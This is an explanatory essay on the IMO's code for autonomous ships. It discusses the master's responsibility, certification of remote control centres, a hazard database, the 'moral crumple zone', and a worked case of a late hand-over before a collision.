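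The Code includes transparency among its principles for both system design and software. Its chapter on remote operations is in the goal-based part, which sets goals, functional requirements and expected performance. This approach allows the display to be a wall of camera views, layers showing the ship's reasoning, or a sparse screen that fills after an alert. Alert management has its own chapter among the principles that apply to every ship under the Code, with a section on autonomous and remote functions.

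The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. But if anyone else is aboard, the master should be too, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. One master could therefore oversee several ships with nobody aboard, but could not follow this rule on two ships with people aboard at the same time.

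In *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, Morgan (2026) calls the master's ability to intervene "a hard condition". This describes the principle fairly, but the condition is not yet legally binding under this Code. The Committee also saw no need for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, so if a master ashore relies on six operators, the company has to work out which decisions each may take. However, the Code does expect the company to document how it divides tasks between itself, the ship and the centre.

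IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. Several delegations thought this schedule unrealistic and suggested entry into force in 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept its 2030 target for adoption.

The Maritime Safety Committee is due to make the next decisions at its 112th session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists for 14 to 18 December 2026. The May working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for the experience-building phase, so the December session is due to develop one, along with a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. The Committee also deferred to that phase a Saudi proposal to add human-automation interaction to the Code. The template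 will matter because a later mandatory code can draw on evidence about missed alerts and slow take-overs only if companies have been asked to record them.

### What counts as proof that supervisors will be aware

A centre should have a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Before issuing one, the flag state or an organisation it recognises, such as a class society, carries out an initial survey. Surveyors inspect and test the centre and its remote functions, and check that ship and centre are compatible. A record accompanying the certificate describes the planned operation, any restrictions on the centre, and the performance of the data connection.

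These provisions produce good evidence about equipment, but they do not require measuring how many planted faults supervisors notice or how long they take to regain awareness after an alert. A centre could pass every test of its data link and controls even if its operators regularly overlooked a yellow flag.

Surveyors can measure situational awareness as the Code defines it, because the definition has the same three parts as Endsley's. A flag state could pause a simulated watch and question the operators, or have the software make a bad turn late in a quiet watch and record whether anyone stops it. It could then base a restriction in the certificate on the result. For example, if most operators caught the bad turn when supervising two ships but not four, the certificate could limit each operator to two.

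Much depends on whether flag states choose to test supervisors' awareness. Flag states also decide whether the data connection is good enough, and where and for how long a ship may operate on a provisional certificate during testing. Two states could approve similar centres on very different evidence about the people who work there. When a ship changes flag, its certificate lapses and the new state must make its own assessment, but the certificate provisions don't require it to test awareness more strictly than the old state did.

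The Code calls for an additional survey after changes that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. A software update that moves an alert to another panel might affect none of these and still make operators slower to respond, so a careful flag state would also repeat the test with people after such updates.

### Certifying a centre with a hazard database

Certifying each pair of ship and centre separately could mean repeating much of the work. The hazard database that Neurohr and colleagues propose would let analysts build on earlier analyses. Their example is the harbour approach described earlier, with a crew aboard and an operator ashore.

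The analysis begins with a diagram of the information that flows between the ship, the data link, the control station and the operator. Analysts then apply prompts to each flow. With the HAZOP method, for example, they might ask what happens if the camera picture is "not provided". They sort the hazards they find into four categories. The examples below are illustrative.

| Category | Hazard at the berth | Possible safeguard |
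|---|---|---|
| Data communication | The only channel fails 50 metres from the quay | A second channel, and a ship that can hold position |
| Human-machine interface | The main display goes dark | A spare display with the same controls |
| Human operator | The operator misjudges how slowly this ship responds to the joystick | Practice on a simulator model of the ship |
| Intended functionality | The camera picture is 5 seconds old, and nothing shows its age | A clock on the picture and a warning when it is late |

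The last category covers equipment that works as designed but has an inadequate design. If the operator's picture is 5 seconds old, a ship moving at 2 knots has travelled about 5 metres further than it shows, so the operator would see more room than there is. A method that looks only for broken parts could miss this hazard because no component has failed.

After certification, the analysts would rewrite their findings in general terms and add them to the database. A second ship using a similar centre could reuse the entry about old pictures but would need figures for its own speed and camera delay. After each later analysis, analysts would add hazards that earlier ones had missed.

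Neurohr and colleagues compared 15 methods of analysis to find out how to fill the database. Technical methods mostly covered the data link and interface, while human-factors methods covered the operator. They suggest either combining two methods or extending one broad method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to all four categories. This method looks for unsafe control actions as well as component failures. They did not grade how well any method covered a category, and they leave building the database to future work.

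Reusing entries would save effort but could also spread mistakes. An entry from a sheltered berth may understate the danger at a berth with a strong cross-current. An entry that lists misreading a display as a possible operator error doesn't show how often it happens. A flag state could use the database to decide which tests to require, but people would still have to take those tests at the desks.

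### Blame without control

After an accident involving a certified centre, the operator's last command is easy to find in the record, but the decisions that shaped it may have been made years earlier in a design meeting or a staffing budget. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people therefore tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over what the system did. She calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the human operator absorbs blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

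One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the indicator light showed only that the system had sent a command to close it. This defect in the display led operators to believe the valve was shut, and they made mistakes that worsened the accident. Another of her cases is the sudden hand-over on Air France Flight 447.

Her argument is about the mismatch between formal and effective control, and it doesn't require operators to be blameless. The University of York raised the same concern when it named blame for uncontrollable failures as a problem for further work after BOAUT.

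A ship needs someone in charge. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each ship to be in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. Other ships, rescue services and coastal authorities need a person who can make a binding decision at once. If the manufacturer, owner, remote centre and operator each hold part of the responsibility, each may assume that another will act.

A responsible master can also prevent accidents by acting well before the last minute. SOLAS forbids owners to stop a master from taking a decision necessary for safety of life at sea. A master with real authority could refuse to take on a fourth ship in a gale, or insist that a ship slow down until its camera works again. On this view, responsibility is chiefly a duty to act in advance, and blame matters because it gives masters a reason to fulfil that duty.

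Both positions require the person who answers for the ship to have the power to affect what it does. They differ when an owner has given somebody the title without that power. Under the Code, this can happen even to a master aboard. In the berthing case, the master would be on the ship because other people are aboard, while an operator ashore might be steering. Unless the master can see what the operator is doing and stop it, the master is responsible for the ship but does not control it.

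Strict liability could reduce the pressure to find a guilty operator, because the liable party would have to pay for damage without anyone having to prove fault. IMO records a call in the Committee for possible strict liability for ships with more autonomy. This would help victims, but it would not settle whether an operator should lose a certificate or face prosecution. gCaptain lists the legal role of the master and the responsibilities of remote operators among the questions that IMO's review found unresolved.

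### A hand-over 40 seconds before a collision

The earlier crossing at equal speeds, with 18 minutes to a collision, is a test case. The software wrongly classes the ferry as overtaking and keeps the ship on its course. It detects the danger 40 seconds before the collision, sounds an alarm, and hands control to the operator.

By then the ship, travelling at 10 knots, is about 206 metres from the point where the tracks cross. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship to travel forward up to 4.5 times its length while turning through 90 degrees, which is 450 metres for a ship 100 metres long. Even an operator who reacted instantly might reduce the damage but could not count on avoiding the ferry.

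| Before the collision | What could have prevented it | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Better tests of the software, an independent monitor, fewer ships per operator | Manufacturer, owner and flag state |
| 18 to 8 minutes | A 30-degree turn | An operator who was watching and could see the ferry |
| 8 to 4 minutes | A 60-degree turn | The same operator, with less time to understand |
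| 40 seconds | Probably nothing the ship could do | Nobody at the centre |

Elish's argument is right about the last row of the table, where giving somebody the controls transfers blame but no useful control. However, the table also shows a ten-minute period when an ordinary turn would have worked, and whether the operator shares responsibility depends on what happens during that period.

In one version, the operator is supervising only this ship. The screen clearly shows a ferry crossing, but the software has wrongly labelled it as overtaking. The operator has authority to slow the ship but spends the ten minutes on a private telephone call. The case for holding the operator responsible is strong, despite the software's error. In another version, the operator is supervising six ships and is dealing with an engine fault on a different one, as the centre's procedures require. No alert draws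 attention to the ferry. The owner chose a workload that left nobody to watch the crossing, so the case for holding the operator responsible is weak, and it is equally weak for a master who had no say in that choice.

In both versions, a log that recorded only who held control would show the automation in control until 40 seconds before the collision, and the operator after that. Investigators would also need to know what the display showed, what other tasks the operator had, and how much time remained when control was transferred. The Code contains a section on data logging, and in the February comments Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS proposed giving port and coastal states, as well as the flag state and investigators, access to the data. Such access would help only if a centre recorded its operators' workload as well as the ship's movements.

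A centre could also agree in advance when responsibility for steering passes to the operator. The operator would become responsible only after accepting the hand-over with at least as much time left as the centre's own trials show people need. Until then, the company would be responsible for the automation's actions. Operators might be tempted to avoid blame by never accepting, so they would still need to have a duty to answer alerts within a set time. If nobody answered, the ship would carry out its fallback manoeuvre, which could be useful with 8 minutes left but not with 40 seconds.
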